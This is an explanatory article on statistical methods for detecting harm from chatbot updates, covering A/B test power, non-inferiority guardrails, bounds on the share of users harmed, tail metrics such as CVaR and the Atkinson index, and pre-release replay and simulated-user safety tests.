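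Using half of one test's data for the search and the other half for confirmation avoids the delay but reduces statistical power. If the full test had an 80% chance of detecting a harm, each half has about a 51% chance of detecting it, and the harm has only a 26% chance of being significant in both.

Graders can also check a finding offline by comparing both versions' replies to the same messages. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses fresh judgements in this way to test suspected changes in a model's behaviour. Because new suspected changes keep coming up, it uses a form of false discovery control that allocates the permitted error gradually instead of waiting for a complete list of p-values. Doubling the number of fresh judgements reduces the smallest detectable difference by about 30%.

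Oversampling helps when a segment is rare but the company can identify its members beforehand. Suppose a chatbot has 20 million users, of whom 30,000 belong to a vulnerable segment. A test that gives each version to 5% of users includes only 1,500 vulnerable users per version. Assigning half the segment to each version would raise this to 15,000, enough to detect the rise from 5% to 6% in the share who get a harmful reply. But it would also put ten times as many vulnerable people on the untested version. If that version is that much worse, the number of additional people who get a harmful reply would be about 150 rather than 15.

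The company can expose fewer vulnerable people to the new version by enlarging only the group on the old version, which most people are using anyway. If that group is four times as large as the other, the company needs 4,750 vulnerable people on the new version instead of 7,600, and 19,000 on the old one.

### Why "no significant harm" does not mean safe

Suppose 50 of 1,000 vulnerable users get a harmful reply from the old version and 60 of 1,000 from the new one. The difference is 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to +3 points. The company could truthfully report no significant increase in harm, although the data are compatible with a rise from 5% to 8%. If the company tested fewer users, it would be even more likely to find no significant increase.

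A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof of an ordinary test, which assumes that the new version does no harm unless there is evidence otherwise. It starts from the assumption that the new version is worse by at least a set margin, and the version passes only if the data rule this out. If the company would tolerate a rise of up to 1 point, the whole confidence interval must lie below +1. The example fails because the interval reaches +3. Choosing the margin requires a judgement about which harms are acceptable.

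A small sample now counts against the update instead of in its favour. If the new version is in fact no worse, the company needs about 7,600 users from the segment on each version for the update to have an 80% chance of passing the test. An article published by INHN, a network for the history of neuropsychopharmacology, argues that a drug trial of any size must include such a test before anyone can formally interpret its result as a lack of effect.

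Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe how Spotify uses non-inferiority tests for its guardrail metrics, which must not get worse by more than a set amount. Spotify recommends releasing a change only if

- at least one success metric improves significantly,
- every guardrail metric passes its non-inferiority test,
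- no metric gets significantly worse, and
- the checks on the experiment itself find no fault.

The guardrail tests need no correction for false positives, however many there are. An update must pass all of them to be released, so adding another never makes the release of a bad update more likely. But each added guardrail makes a good update more likely to fail. If a harmless update has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it has a 0.8^10, or 11%, chance of passing them all. To keep the overall chance at 80% with ten guardrails and one success metric, Schultzberg and colleagues would design each test for about 98% power, which takes roughly twice as many users as 80% power.

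A company could apply the same rule to segments, requiring an update to pass separately for teenagers, heavy users and people with signs of distress. The rarest segment would then determine how large the test had to be.

### Should safety checks accept more false alarms?

Correcting for many tests makes each real harm harder to detect, so statisticians disagree about how strictly to correct when the outcome is harm. In its guidance on clinical trial statistics, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers corrections appropriate when researchers run significance tests on safety data. But it adds that missing a real harm is "usually of more concern" than raising a false alarm. It also recommends confidence intervals, which show the uncertainty about rare events.

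An analyst can detect considerably more harm by using a looser threshold. For example, a segment might have 7,600 users on each version and a real rise in harm from 5% to 6%. If the analyst tests only for harm and accepts a 10% chance of a false alarm instead of 2.5%, her chance of detecting the rise goes from 80% to 94%. But the expected number of false alarms in 100 segments with no effect also goes from 2.5 to 10.

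Whether that is a worthwhile trade-off depends on what happens after an alarm. If someone reads 200 conversations each time, ten false alarms do much less harm than missing a rise in dangerous replies. But if each alarm cancels an update, false alarms can do serious harm, because the update may also fix dangerous behaviour in the old version. Peto makes a similar point about medicine, where chance subgroup results could lead doctors to withhold a good treatment from millions of people. A team that keeps investigating false alarms may also start to ignore alarms.

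In its guidance, the FDA accepts p-values as a way to flag safety results for a closer look, and it wants researchers to assess and report possible harm in a subgroup. But it warns that regulators are unlikely to accept a safety conclusion that rests only on an exploratory subgroup analysis. A chatbot company could likewise investigate on weak evidence but require stronger evidence before abandoning an update. It would still have to decide what to do with the update while it investigates. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant despite a weak warning about emotional reliance, but it could have kept the old version until it had a clearer answer.

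## How many users could be worse off when the average rises

Suppose an update raises the share of satisfied users from 53% to 55.5%. Some people may have been satisfied with the old version but not with the new one. An A/B test can't measure how many, no matter how large it is, because the company sees each user on only one version.

With a yes-or-no outcome, there are four kinds of user. The test supplies two numbers, 53% and 55.5%, and the four shares must add up to 100%. That makes three equations for four unknowns, so many different populations fit the same result. Here are three of them:

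| Kind of user | Population A | Population B | Population C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with both versions | 53% | 51% | 8.5% |
| Satisfied with neither | 44.5% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Satisfied only with the new one (helped) | 2.5% | 4.5% | 47% |
| Satisfied only with the old one (harmed) | 0% | 2% | 44.5% |

The last row is the fraction negatively affected (FNA), the share of users whose own outcome is worse under the new version. By testing more users, the company could measure the 53% and the 55.5% more precisely, but it still couldn't tell which column describes its users. Kallus proves that data can determine the FNA only if, for practically every user, recorded characteristics predict the outcome with certainty under at least one version, and nobody can predict satisfaction that well.

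A company could instead give the same person the old version one week and the new version the next. But it would then have to assume that her second week would have gone like her first if she had kept the old version. She may have had different problems that week or learned something from the first version.

### The smallest and largest possible share

The data do limit the FNA. Let μ₀ be the share of users satisfied with the old version and μ₁ the share satisfied with the new one. A harmed user is someone for whom two things are true: she would be satisfied with the old version, which has probability μ₀, and dissatisfied with the new one, which has probability 1 − μ₁. Two things can't both be true more often than the rarer of them, so

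FNA ≤ min(μ₀, 1 − μ₁)

If the two probabilities add up to more than 1, they must overlap by at least the excess, so

FNA ≥ max(μ₀ + (1 − μ₁) − 1, 0) = max(μ₀ − μ₁, 0)

Statisticians call these the Fréchet-Hoeffding inequalities. In the example they put the FNA between 0 and 44.5%.

Kallus applies them separately to users with the same characteristics X, then averages over all users:

E[max(−CATE(X), 0)] ≤ FNA ≤ E[min(μ₀(X), 1 − μ₁(X))]

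He also proves that the bounds are sharp, which means that every value in the range is correct for some possible population consistent with the data. No analysis of the same data can narrow the range without a further assumption.

Now suppose the company can divide the users in the example into two segments:

| Segment | Share of users | Satisfied, old → new | Smallest contribution to FNA | Largest contribution to FNA |
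|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most users | 90% | 50% → 55% | 0% | 40.5% |
| Frequent advice seekers | 10% | 80% → 60% | 2% | 4% |
| All users | 100% | 53% → 55.5% | 2% | 44.5% |

Satisfaction fell by 20 points among the advice seekers, so the update harmed at least a fifth of them, or 2% of all users. This rules out population A. The upper bound is still 44.5%. In each segment, the bound is the smaller of two shares, the users satisfied with the old version and the users dissatisfied with the new one. The dissatisfied share is smaller in both segments, so averaging the two bounds gives the same result as before.

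To lower the upper bound, the company needs to separate people who are easy to please from those who are hard to please. Suppose half of the larger segment goes from 90% to 95% satisfied and the other half from 10% to 15%. Then the users who are worse off in these halves can make up at most 2.25% and 4.5% of all users, so the upper bound falls to 10.75%. The lower bound stays at 2% because neither half did worse on average.

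*Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (Liang and Wu, 2025) shows that these two kinds of split are enough to give the sharp bounds. One separates users by whether the average effect is negative, and the other by whether μ₀ and μ₁ add up to more than 1, which makes at most four segments. Splitting further never widens the bounds. In data from an HIV trial, the estimated share of patients who would do worse on a drug combination than on a single drug was between 0 and 43.6% without patient characteristics, and between 0.4% and 31.8% with them. The 0.4% could be due to sampling error, so the trial gave no firm evidence that the combination harmed anyone.

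### False proof of harm

Noise can also raise the lower bound above zero when nobody was harmed. Suppose an update affects no one, and an analyst estimates its effect in 100 equal segments with a standard error of 1 point each. About half the estimates will be negative by chance. The formula counts these as harm and leaves out the positive ones, so the lower bound will be about 0.4% on average.

Liang and Wu simulated trials of 500 people each, in which the true share harmed was 0.1%. When they put the predictions from one common machine learning method straight into the formula, the resulting range averaged 2.5% to 11.7% and missed the true value in all 1,000 trials.

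As with the honest trees described earlier, the analyst can fix this by choosing the groups with one part of the data and measuring the effects with the rest. If she picks the wrong groups, the measured harm will tend to be too small, so it is still a valid lower bound, apart from sampling error. Kallus builds his estimates this way. In an A/B test, the company knows the assignment probabilities, so the estimates remain valid even if the model of users' effects is wrong.

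### An assumption that narrows the range

The upper bound of 44.5% describes an odd population, in which nobody is dissatisfied with both versions. It seems more natural that a user who likes one version is also more likely than others in her segment to like the other. If so, the harmed share of a segment is at most μ₀ × (1 − μ₁), which is what it would be if the two outcomes were unrelated. For the two segments in the table, this gives

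0.9 × 0.50 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.80 × 0.40 = 23%

*Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (Scauda, Freidling and Zhao, 2026) gives results both with and without an assumption of this kind. An A/B test can't check the assumption. It is reasonable for an update that fixes bugs or adds knowledge, but less so for a change of tone, because people who liked a blunt chatbot may be the ones who dislike a warm one.

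### How much the worst-affected users lose

The FNA doesn't measure the size of each loss. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes size into account by averaging the effect among the worst-affected share of users. In the earlier example where 1% of users lost 0.50 and the rest gained 0.02, the CVaR is −0.50 for the worst 1%, −0.084 for the worst 5% and +0.0148, the ATE, for everyone. This CVaR depends on individual effects, which nobody observes. A company can directly measure the average outcome of the least satisfied 5% on each version, but the two groups may be different kinds of people.

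In Kallus's example with numerical scores, the scores follow the same bell curve under both versions, with a standard deviation of 1, so the A/B test finds no difference. If every user would get the same score on either version, the worst-affected tenth lose nothing. If each user's two scores are unrelated, the worst-affected tenth lose an average of about 2.5 points, and if the two scores are exact opposites, they lose about 3.5.

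The CATE bounds the CVaR from one side. A company can group users only by characteristics it has recorded, and the worst-affected 5% it can identify this way can't have lost more on average than the 5% who were truly worst affected. If the identified group lost 0.03 on average, the truly worst-affected 5% lost at least that much on average. They could have lost far more, because the CATE averages the effects on users who share the same recorded characteristics.

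For a yes-or-no outcome, each person's effect is −1, 0 or +1, and the CVaR follows from the FNA and the ATE. Take the worst-affected share s of users:

- If s is no larger than the FNA, everyone in the group was harmed, and the mean effect is −1.
- If s is larger, the group also includes unaffected people, and the mean is −FNA/s.
- If s is so large that it includes some people who were helped, everyone left out was helped too. Those people make up 1 − s of all users and gained 1 each. The group's total is therefore ATE − (1 − s), and dividing by s gives 1 − (1 − ATE)/s.

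The CVaR is the largest of the three values:

CVaR = max(−1, −FNA/s, 1 − (1 − ATE)/s)

When s is 1, the last term equals the ATE, as it should. *What's the Harm?* states the formula with ATE − 1 in place of 1 − ATE, which would put the mean effect above 1, but the proof in the same paper leads to the version here.

In the two-segment example, the FNA is between 2% and 44.5%, so the mean effect is between −0.20 and −1 on the worst-affected tenth and between −0.04 and −0.89 on the worst-affected half. From the CATE alone, we could conclude only that the mean effect on that half is at most zero, because the others' average gain of 0.05 would offset the advice seekers' losses. But nobody can gain 0.05 on a yes-or-no outcome. A few people gained 1 and most gained nothing, so the worst-affected half excludes the people whose gains would offset the losses.

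### A change to job counselling in France

Kallus applied both measures to data from a large experiment that randomly assigned unemployed people in France to standard services, intensive counselling from a public agency, or similar counselling from private agencies. He estimated that switching from private to public counselling would raise the share of people back in work within six months by 1.22 percentage points (90% confidence interval −0.35 to 2.8). A policymaker might accept the switch, especially if the public programme cost less.

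Kallus then estimated the CATE from characteristics such as age, education, work experience, salary target, region and reason for unemployment. He found, with 90% confidence, that the switch would lower the average chance of finding work in a group making up 56% of the people. When he used only four characteristics (age, leaving school early, African origin and living in the Paris region), he found no significant harm.

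The 56% is the size of a group whose average can fall even if the switch makes no difference to most of its members, so it is not the share of people harmed. With a yes-or-no outcome, the people helped outnumber the people harmed whenever the ATE is positive, so no more than half can be harmed. Here the limit is lower. The rise of 1.22 points was a 4.9% increase, which means about 25% of people found work under private counselling, and only they could be worse off after the switch.

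The bounds on the FNA lead to a similar conclusion. The lower bound for the switch was zero until Kallus took people's characteristics into account, which raised it above zero even after allowing for sampling error, so some people must have been worse off. The same was true of moving from standard services to either kind of counselling.

### Outcomes with more than two values

When an outcome varies by degree, as satisfaction scores and hours of sleep do, the average can rise even if most users are worse off. For example, if 60% of users lose 0.01 and 40% gain 0.05, the average rises by 0.014.

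A company can sometimes use such scores to prove harm without dividing users into segments. Suppose 8% of users score 2 or less out of 10 on the new version, compared with 5% on the old one. Then at least 3% of users must have dropped from above 2 to 2 or below. The analyst looks for the cut-off with the largest gap. *Sharp Design-based Inference for Quantiles of Individual Treatment Effects* (Du and Li, 2026) uses such gaps to put confidence limits on individual effects, such as the effect that a tenth of users fall below. These limits rely only on random assignment, and in large samples they are at least as tight as the sharp bounds that don't use user characteristics.

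Counting losers has a drawback when outcomes come in degrees, because it can rank versions in a circle. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) raises this objection. Here is an invented case with three equal groups of users and their scores on three versions:

| Group | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Third | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Moving from A to B makes two thirds of users worse off, as does moving from B to C or from C back to A. A company that rejected every update with more losers than winners would reject all three moves, even though the average score is always 2. This can't happen with a yes-or-no outcome, because the share of winners minus the share of losers equals the ATE.

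An update can also harm people in more than one way, for example by giving worse answers or by keeping them chatting late into the night. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) derives separate bounds for direct harm and for harm through an intermediate step. In the paper's example, nobody is worse off overall, yet each route on its own harms half the people. Applying the method to a chatbot would require assuming that users with the same recorded characteristics chat for longer or shorter times for reasons unrelated to how they would fare. An A/B test doesn't guarantee this, because users decide when to stop.

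### What a wide range is good for

These ranges are often too wide to be reassuring. In a field experiment with pawnshop customers, *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) estimates that between 28% and 96% of borrowers benefited on one outcome, even after adjusting for the branch and the day of the week. A company with a similar result could not tell whether nearly all of its users benefited or most did not.

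The lower bound is more useful. If it is clearly above zero, the company can't claim that the update harmed nobody, whatever it assumes about its users. But a lower bound of zero doesn't rule out harm, because the company may lack data on the user characteristic that would reveal it.

The upper bound becomes informative when the bad outcome is rare. In the earlier test of harmful replies, the rate rose by 2 percentage points among heavy users, who were 5% of all users, and fell slightly among the others. The share of all users who got a harmful reply only because of the update was at least 0.05 × 2% = 0.1%. It was at most 2.1%, the share who got a harmful reply from the new version. For a chatbot with a billion users, that is between 1 million and 21 million people. If the company had measured satisfaction instead, it might have been unable to rule out harm to almost half its users.

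A company can also use the bounds to choose who gets a new version first. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) develops rules for making this choice while keeping the share of people harmed below a chosen limit. Scauda and colleagues rank groups by average gain divided by worst-case harm. In the satisfaction example, both halves of the larger segment gain 5 points on average, but the update could harm up to 5% of the easily pleased half and up to 10% of the other half. The easily pleased half would so get the update first, and the advice seekers would keep the old version.

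## Metrics that follow the worst outcomes

An A/B test can't show exactly how many users an update harmed, but it can show how bad the worst outcomes are on each version. Suppose 100 users on each version rate their week with the chatbot from 0 to 10:

| Score | Users on the old version | Users on the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 80 |
| 8 | 80 | 0 |
| 5 | 16 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 |

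Most people like the new version slightly better, but the number of very unhappy users doubles from 4 to 8. Each group contains 20 teenagers, whose average rises from 6.8 to 7.2, and 80 adults, whose average rises from 7.4 to 8.05. Here are the mean and five measures that a company could report beside it, with Y for a user's score:

| Measure | Formula | Old → new |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | E[Y] | 7.28 → 7.88 |
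| 10th percentile | Lowest score that at least 10% of users are at or below | 5 → 5 |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR), worst 10% | Mean of Y among the 10% of users with the lowest scores | 3.8 → 1.8 |
| Rate of very low scores | P(Y ≤ 2) | 4% → 8% |
| Lowest segment mean | min(teenagers' mean, adults' mean) | 6.8 → 7.2 |
| Atkinson index of inequality | 1 − (mean of √Y)² / mean of Y | 0.016 → 0.041 |

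A company that added only the 10th percentile and the lowest segment mean would still see no sign of trouble.

### Differences between quantiles

A quantile is the score that a given share of users are at or below, so the 10th percentile is the 0.1 quantile. The quantile treatment effect compares the two versions at the same quantile:

QTE(u) = q₁(u) − q₀(u)

Here q₁(u) is the u-quantile on the new version and q₀(u) is the u-quantile on the old one. In the example, QTE(0.1) is 0, but QTE(0.05) is −4 because the 5th percentile falls from 5 to 1. Measuring only one quantile can therefore miss a large change at a slightly lower one.

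Liu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Large-Scale Online Experimentation with Quantile Metrics*, compare two imaginary websites with the same average loading time. One loads every page in 0.5 seconds, while the other loads 90% of pages instantly and 10% in 5 seconds, which feels slow. They recommend the 90th percentile for finding such problems, but by the usual definition it would miss this one, because the second site's 90th percentile is 0 seconds and its 91st is 5 seconds.

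Plotting the difference at every quantile avoids this problem. In an example from *Straightforward Bayesian A/B testing with Dirichlet posteriors* (2025), the new version had lower click rates up to about the 20th percentile and higher ones above it.

A change in the lowest tenth's score can differ from the update's effect on the people who were in that tenth, because the update can change who is in it. Suppose that among ten users, Ana would score 1 on the old version and 6 on the new one, Ben would score 6 on the old version and 1 on the new one, and the other eight would score 8 on both. The two versions produce the same set of scores, so the lowest score is 1 on both and every quantile treatment effect is zero. Yet Ana, who was in the lowest tenth, gains 5 points, and Ben, who replaces her there, loses 5.

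The two quantities match only if the update leaves everyone's rank unchanged. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) calls this assumption implausible in many settings and notes that it generally can't be tested with data. Quantile differences also tend to understate how much individuals are affected. The average of the squared quantile differences is never larger than the average of the squared individual effects, a standard result that *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Networks, Panels, and other Outcome Matrices* (2022) restates.

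*The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* nevertheless argues for using these metrics, because someone who must choose one version for everybody should care only about the range of outcomes each version produces, which an experiment measures directly. That argument is reasonable if it doesn't matter who ends up with the worst outcomes, but weaker if Ben has a special claim not to be made worse off.

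### How bad, and how many

CVaR takes account of everything below the quantile. For the worst share s of users, with q as the s-quantile,

CVaR = q − E[max(q − Y, 0)] / s

On the new version, 8% of users are 4 points below the 10th percentile of 5, so the CVaR is 5 − (0.08 × 4)/0.10 = 1.8. CVaR describes the worst outcomes on each version, which may not belong to the users who lost the most from the update. Kallus showed that an experiment can only put bounds on those individual losses.

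CVaR gives no more information than the mean when bad outcomes are rarer than the chosen tail. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* for outcomes that take a limited set of values. For example, if a grader gives harmful conversations 0 and all others 1, and the harmful share rises from 0.2% to 0.4%, the mean falls by 0.002 and the CVaR of the worst 5% falls by 0.04. The drop in CVaR is 20 times as large, but so is its standard error, so the evidence is the same. A smaller tail would avoid this problem but leave less data. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that choosing the tail in practice is not a fully solved problem.

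CVaR can also rank models the same way as the mean when one model is worse at everything. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used AI judges to score 11 models' replies to 901 socially sensitive prompts. The mean and the CVaR of the worst 5% rank the models identically, except that two adjacent models swap places. The highest mean is about 14 times the lowest, while the highest CVaR is only 5 times the lowest. These main results only weakly support the paper's claim that averages hide large differences in the worst replies. CVaR is more useful when, as in the opening example, most users gain but the lowest scores get worse.

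A threshold rate is the share of outcomes beyond a fixed limit, such as conversations that graders score at 7 or more out of 10 for severity. It is easy to explain and suits rare harms, but it doesn't measure how far beyond the limit an outcome is. If the eight users who scored 1 had scored 0, the rate of scores at or below 2 would still be 8%. The result also depends heavily on the limit, so a company should set it before the test. A company that chose 5 would find no change, because 20% of users score 5 or less on both versions.

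Rates also depend on what people ask. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would use extreme amounts of computing resources, and the estimates varied substantially with the set of prompts. A rate measured on one set of prompts may therefore poorly predict the rate among real users.

### The worst-off segment

The lowest segment mean is useful when a company knows which groups to worry about. In the opening example it rises because happy teenagers outweigh the few who became very unhappy. It also doesn't reflect harm to any segment whose mean stays above the lowest. If the adults' average had fallen from 7.4 to 7.2, the lowest segment mean would have been the same.

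The lowest segment average is partly due to chance and tends to be too low, especially if some segments are small. The lowest-scoring segment may also differ between versions. Comparing each segment with itself across versions and reporting the largest drop avoids this second problem, but the analyst must still correct for picking the most extreme result from many segments.

### LinkedIn's inequality index

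LinkedIn looked for uneven effects without naming segments first. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Experimentation*, describe how the company added the Atkinson index, a measure economists use for income inequality, to its A/B tests. For n users with values x₁ to xₙ, such as numbers of visits, the index is

A = 1 − [(x₁^(1−ε) + ... + xₙ^(1−ε)) / n]^(1/(1−ε)) / mean of x

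The parameter ε, which can't be 1 in this formula, expresses how much the decision-maker dislikes inequality. The index is 0 when everyone has the same value and rises as the values spread out.

Suppose ten users each visit once a day. One update raises everyone to 2 visits. Another raises four users to 4.25 and lowers six to 0.5. The mean is 2 both times. With ε = 0.5, the index is 0 after the first update. After the second, the mean of the square roots is 1.249, so

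A = 1 − 1.249² / 2 = 0.22

Someone with this aversion would give up 22% of all visits to have the rest shared equally.

LinkedIn used a choice experiment to find a manager's ε. The manager imagines running a company that expects a million visits a week, 95% of them from half its users. Engineers can reduce that share to 70%, but total visits will fall. The lowest total the manager would accept determines ε. A minimum of about 910,000 visits implies an ε of 0.2, and about 749,000 implies 0.5.

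The choice of ε can reverse a decision. Multiplying the mean by 1 − A gives the score that, if every user had it, the decision-maker would consider just as good as the actual scores. In the opening example, this score rises from 7.17 to 7.55 with ε = 0.5, so the manager would release the update despite the greater inequality. With ε = 2, it falls from 6.58 to 5.18, so she would reject it. High aversion to inequality doesn't work for measures such as visits, because a single user with zero visits makes the index 1 if ε is above 1.

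LinkedIn calculated the index for both groups in every experiment and tested the difference. It also estimated the effect on the whole site, because a test may include only some members. If a feature helps moderately active members catch up with very active ones, inequality falls among the members tested. But inequality can rise across the site if the test left out the least active members, who now lag further behind.

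Every month, a core team reviewed the experiments that had most increased or decreased inequality. The team asked the people who ran each experiment what they had intended, then met with them to discuss the result. When inequality had risen, the team usually recommended finding out which groups of users had a wider gap between them, such as users in different countries or those with stronger and weaker professional networks. The team kept a record of each case.

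After more than a year and thousands of experiments, Saint-Jacques and colleagues reported that changes that were neutral on average often affected some users. In one case, a team promoted a feature without reducing average use of the rest of the site, but inequality in engagement rose, and LinkedIn eventually cancelled the feature. Many effects were unintended. Improvements to speed and reliability particularly helped the least active members, perhaps because they had slower phones and connections.

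LinkedIn announced the programme in March 2020, according to Fortune (2020). *Representation-Aware Experimentation* (Friedberg, Ambler and Saint-Jacques, 2022) describes another tool, which compares the averages of named groups. For two groups, its statistic is 4(p − 0.5)², where p is the first group's mean divided by the sum of both means. The statistic is 0.04 when p is 40% and 0.01 when p is 45%. The system sends an alert only when the change is still statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction across all the comparisons.

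Both LinkedIn measures need the mean beside them. They improve when the better-off lose, and they are zero when everyone is equally badly off.

### When more use counts as a gain

The main objection to using such an index for a chatbot is that LinkedIn applied it mostly to engagement. Saint-Jacques and colleagues report that notifications reduced inequality by bringing the least active members back to the site, which may well help people when the site is for finding jobs. For example, a notification about new vacancies raised job applications and engagement, especially among members with weak networks.

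Using a chatbot more can itself be harmful. Suppose nine people chat for an hour a day and a tenth person, who is lonely, chats for ten minutes. If an update makes her so dependent on the chatbot that she also chats for an hour, the average rises and the index falls to zero, so both measures improve because she became more dependent.

For this and the other tail measures, the outcome therefore has to be welfare or harm, such as hours of sleep, whether the chatbot solved the problem, or how often graders found a harmful reply. In the earlier example, easily swayed users gave more thumbs up as they received more harmful replies, so a company that looked at the lowest tenth of ratings would miss them.

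An inequality index is a poor measure of harmful replies. If one user in a hundred gets all the severely harmful replies, the index is high. If an update then gives every user as many as that one user got, the index falls to zero, even though the number of these replies has risen a hundredfold. A threshold rate, such as the share of users who get at least one severely harmful reply, is a better measure because it would rise from 1% to 100%.

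### Noise in the tail

Tail measures are noisier than the mean because few users are in the tail. For n independent users, the standard error of the u-quantile is about

√(u × (1 − u) / n) / f

where f is the density of users around that score. With few users nearby, f is small and the error large. If scores follow a bell curve, detecting a shift of a given size takes this many times as many users as it would with the mean:

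| Tail | Quantile | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Lowest 5% | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| Lowest 1% | 14 | 21 |

Harm to the worst-off users lowers the CVaR, the average score of the lowest 5%, much more than it lowers the mean. If everyone in the lowest 5% loses a point and nobody else changes, the CVaR falls by a full point and the mean by only 0.05. Measured in standard errors, the fall in the CVaR is about eight times as large as the fall in the mean. This advantage shrinks if the harmed users started with high scores, because their losses may not take them into the lowest 5%.

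Several events from the same user make the error even larger. Liu and colleagues found that treating LinkedIn's page loads as independent would produce false alarms in 61% of tests instead of 5%. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples users and recalculates the quantile, gave valid error estimates but took days. Their 2019 method applies the delta method to each user's totals. It ran over 500 times faster than the bootstrap, handled 300 billion rows of data a day, and gave materially different results in only about 2% of cases.

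By 2020, Snap was calculating quantile effects daily for all its A/B tests. But Wang and Zhang (2020) explain in *CONQ* that Snap used quantiles for technical performance, such as page loading times, and generally looked only at averages for engagement.

A company may want to monitor the worst outcomes continuously so it can stop a harmful test early. Lu and Oh (2026), in *CAQ*, simulated repeated checks of the 90th percentile when the two versions were identical. A standard method designed for a single check raised a false alarm in 36% of tests. Another method, which allowed for repeated checks but treated events from the same user as independent, raised one in 34%. Their own method, which accounts for both repeated checks and the dependence between a user's events, raised one in 1.2%. Because it is cautious, it often misses small differences. It detected a difference of a tenth of a standard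 deviation only 29% of the time, but one twice as large 90% of the time. *Asymptotic Anytime-Valid Quantile Inference under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) extends continuous monitoring to data with noise added to protect each user's privacy.

### Limits on the worst replies

Quantile risk control tests whether one version's worst outcomes stay within an acceptable limit. The simplest case uses only the highest severity score in a sample. If more than 5% of all conversations scored above 3, the chance that 59 randomly chosen ones would all score 3 or less would be below 0.95^59, or 4.8%. So if the highest score among 59 is 3, the company can be 95% confident that at least 95% of all conversations score 3 or less. Reaching the same confidence about 99.9% of conversations requires a sample of about 3,000.

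*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) generalised this idea by using all the ordered scores to set upper limits on quantiles and on measures built from them, such as CVaR. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a chatbot based on Flan-T5-XXL, a language model now several years old. The study compared 20 system prompts using 3,500 user messages. A prompt passed if, with 95% confidence, at least 92.5% of replies had a toxicity score of 0.05 or less. The study then selected the most helpful prompt that passed.

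The prompt with the best average helpfulness, which instructed the chatbot to "provide accurate information, share wisdom, and be friendly", failed. The chosen prompt instructed it to spread positivity, share knowledge and be kind. Few people would guess from the wording which prompt was riskier.

The guarantee holds only if the test messages are like those the chatbot will receive after release. Zollo and colleagues calculated a limit of 0.00078 on median toxicity from ordinary messages, but when they switched to deliberately hostile ones, the median was 0.00083. Correcting for the change gave a valid limit of 0.015, about 18 times the actual median.

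In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) controlled the CVaR of toxicity in replies from Llama 2 7B. Their system generates replies until an automatic scorer rates one below a cut-off. The method sets this cut-off using human ratings, but this experiment used another classifier's ratings instead. The less the scorer agrees with the ratings, the more replies the system must generate.

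Their guarantee holds only in large samples. When Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, using 200 examples to set the cut-off, the CVaR stayed within the limit in only about 84% of repetitions, too few to count as valid. Older methods always stayed within the limit but were far too cautious. The paper's new method stayed within the limit in 90% to 96% of repetitions and came much closer to it. It was tested on medical images, photographs and Reddit comments, not on chatbots.

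An A/B test suits these methods fairly well because its conversations come from real users instead of prepared prompts. The company should sample one conversation per user, since the guarantees assume independent data. It would also need to recheck the limit after release, as people bring new problems to the chatbot. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) develops a way to keep adjusting a system as the data change, but notes that controlling the tail is difficult because the events that matter most are seen least often.

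## Tests built from rare and difficult conversations

An A/B test includes only as many dangerous conversations as its users happen to have. A company can study more of them by checking how the new version replies to messages from difficult past conversations or from simulated people in crisis. A bad reply in such a test harms nobody, and the old and new versions can answer the same message.

### Three kinds of test

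OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released that April, covers three such tests:

| Test | What the new version gets | What the grader checks | What the result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging prompts | Real conversations that earlier models handled badly | The final reply | Share of acceptable replies in hard cases |
| Replay | A random sample of recent conversations, each cut off after a user's message | The next reply | Estimated rate of bad replies in ordinary use |
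| Simulated users | A long conversation with a simulated, deliberately difficult user | Every reply | Share of acceptable replies under sustained pressure |

OpenAI uses challenging prompts and simulated users to score its models from 0 to 1. It chose the situations because they are hard, so a score of 0.95 doesn't mean that 5% of replies in ordinary use are unsafe.

A low score can also be a false alarm. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hateful content, down from 0.943 for the previous model. OpenAI investigated and found that the drop came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

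Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, explain how replay works at OpenAI. The team

1. picks random user messages from recent conversations with the old version,
2. keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest,
3. has the new version write the next reply,
4. has an AI model label that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and
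5. after release, labels real replies in the same way to check the forecast.

The old version wrote the earlier replies in each conversation, and the new version adds only one reply. Replay could therefore miss a harm that develops as someone responds to the new version over many messages. In early trials, though, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. The sample also leaves out temporary chats and anyone who doesn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. If people prefer temporary chats for their most private problems, replay will include too few conversations about them.

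### How well the tests predict real use

Williams and colleagues compared forecasts for three updates of the GPT-5 series with what happened after release. They had forecasts from both replay and challenging prompts for nine kinds of disallowed content. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, while challenging prompts did so in 7, which is close to chance.

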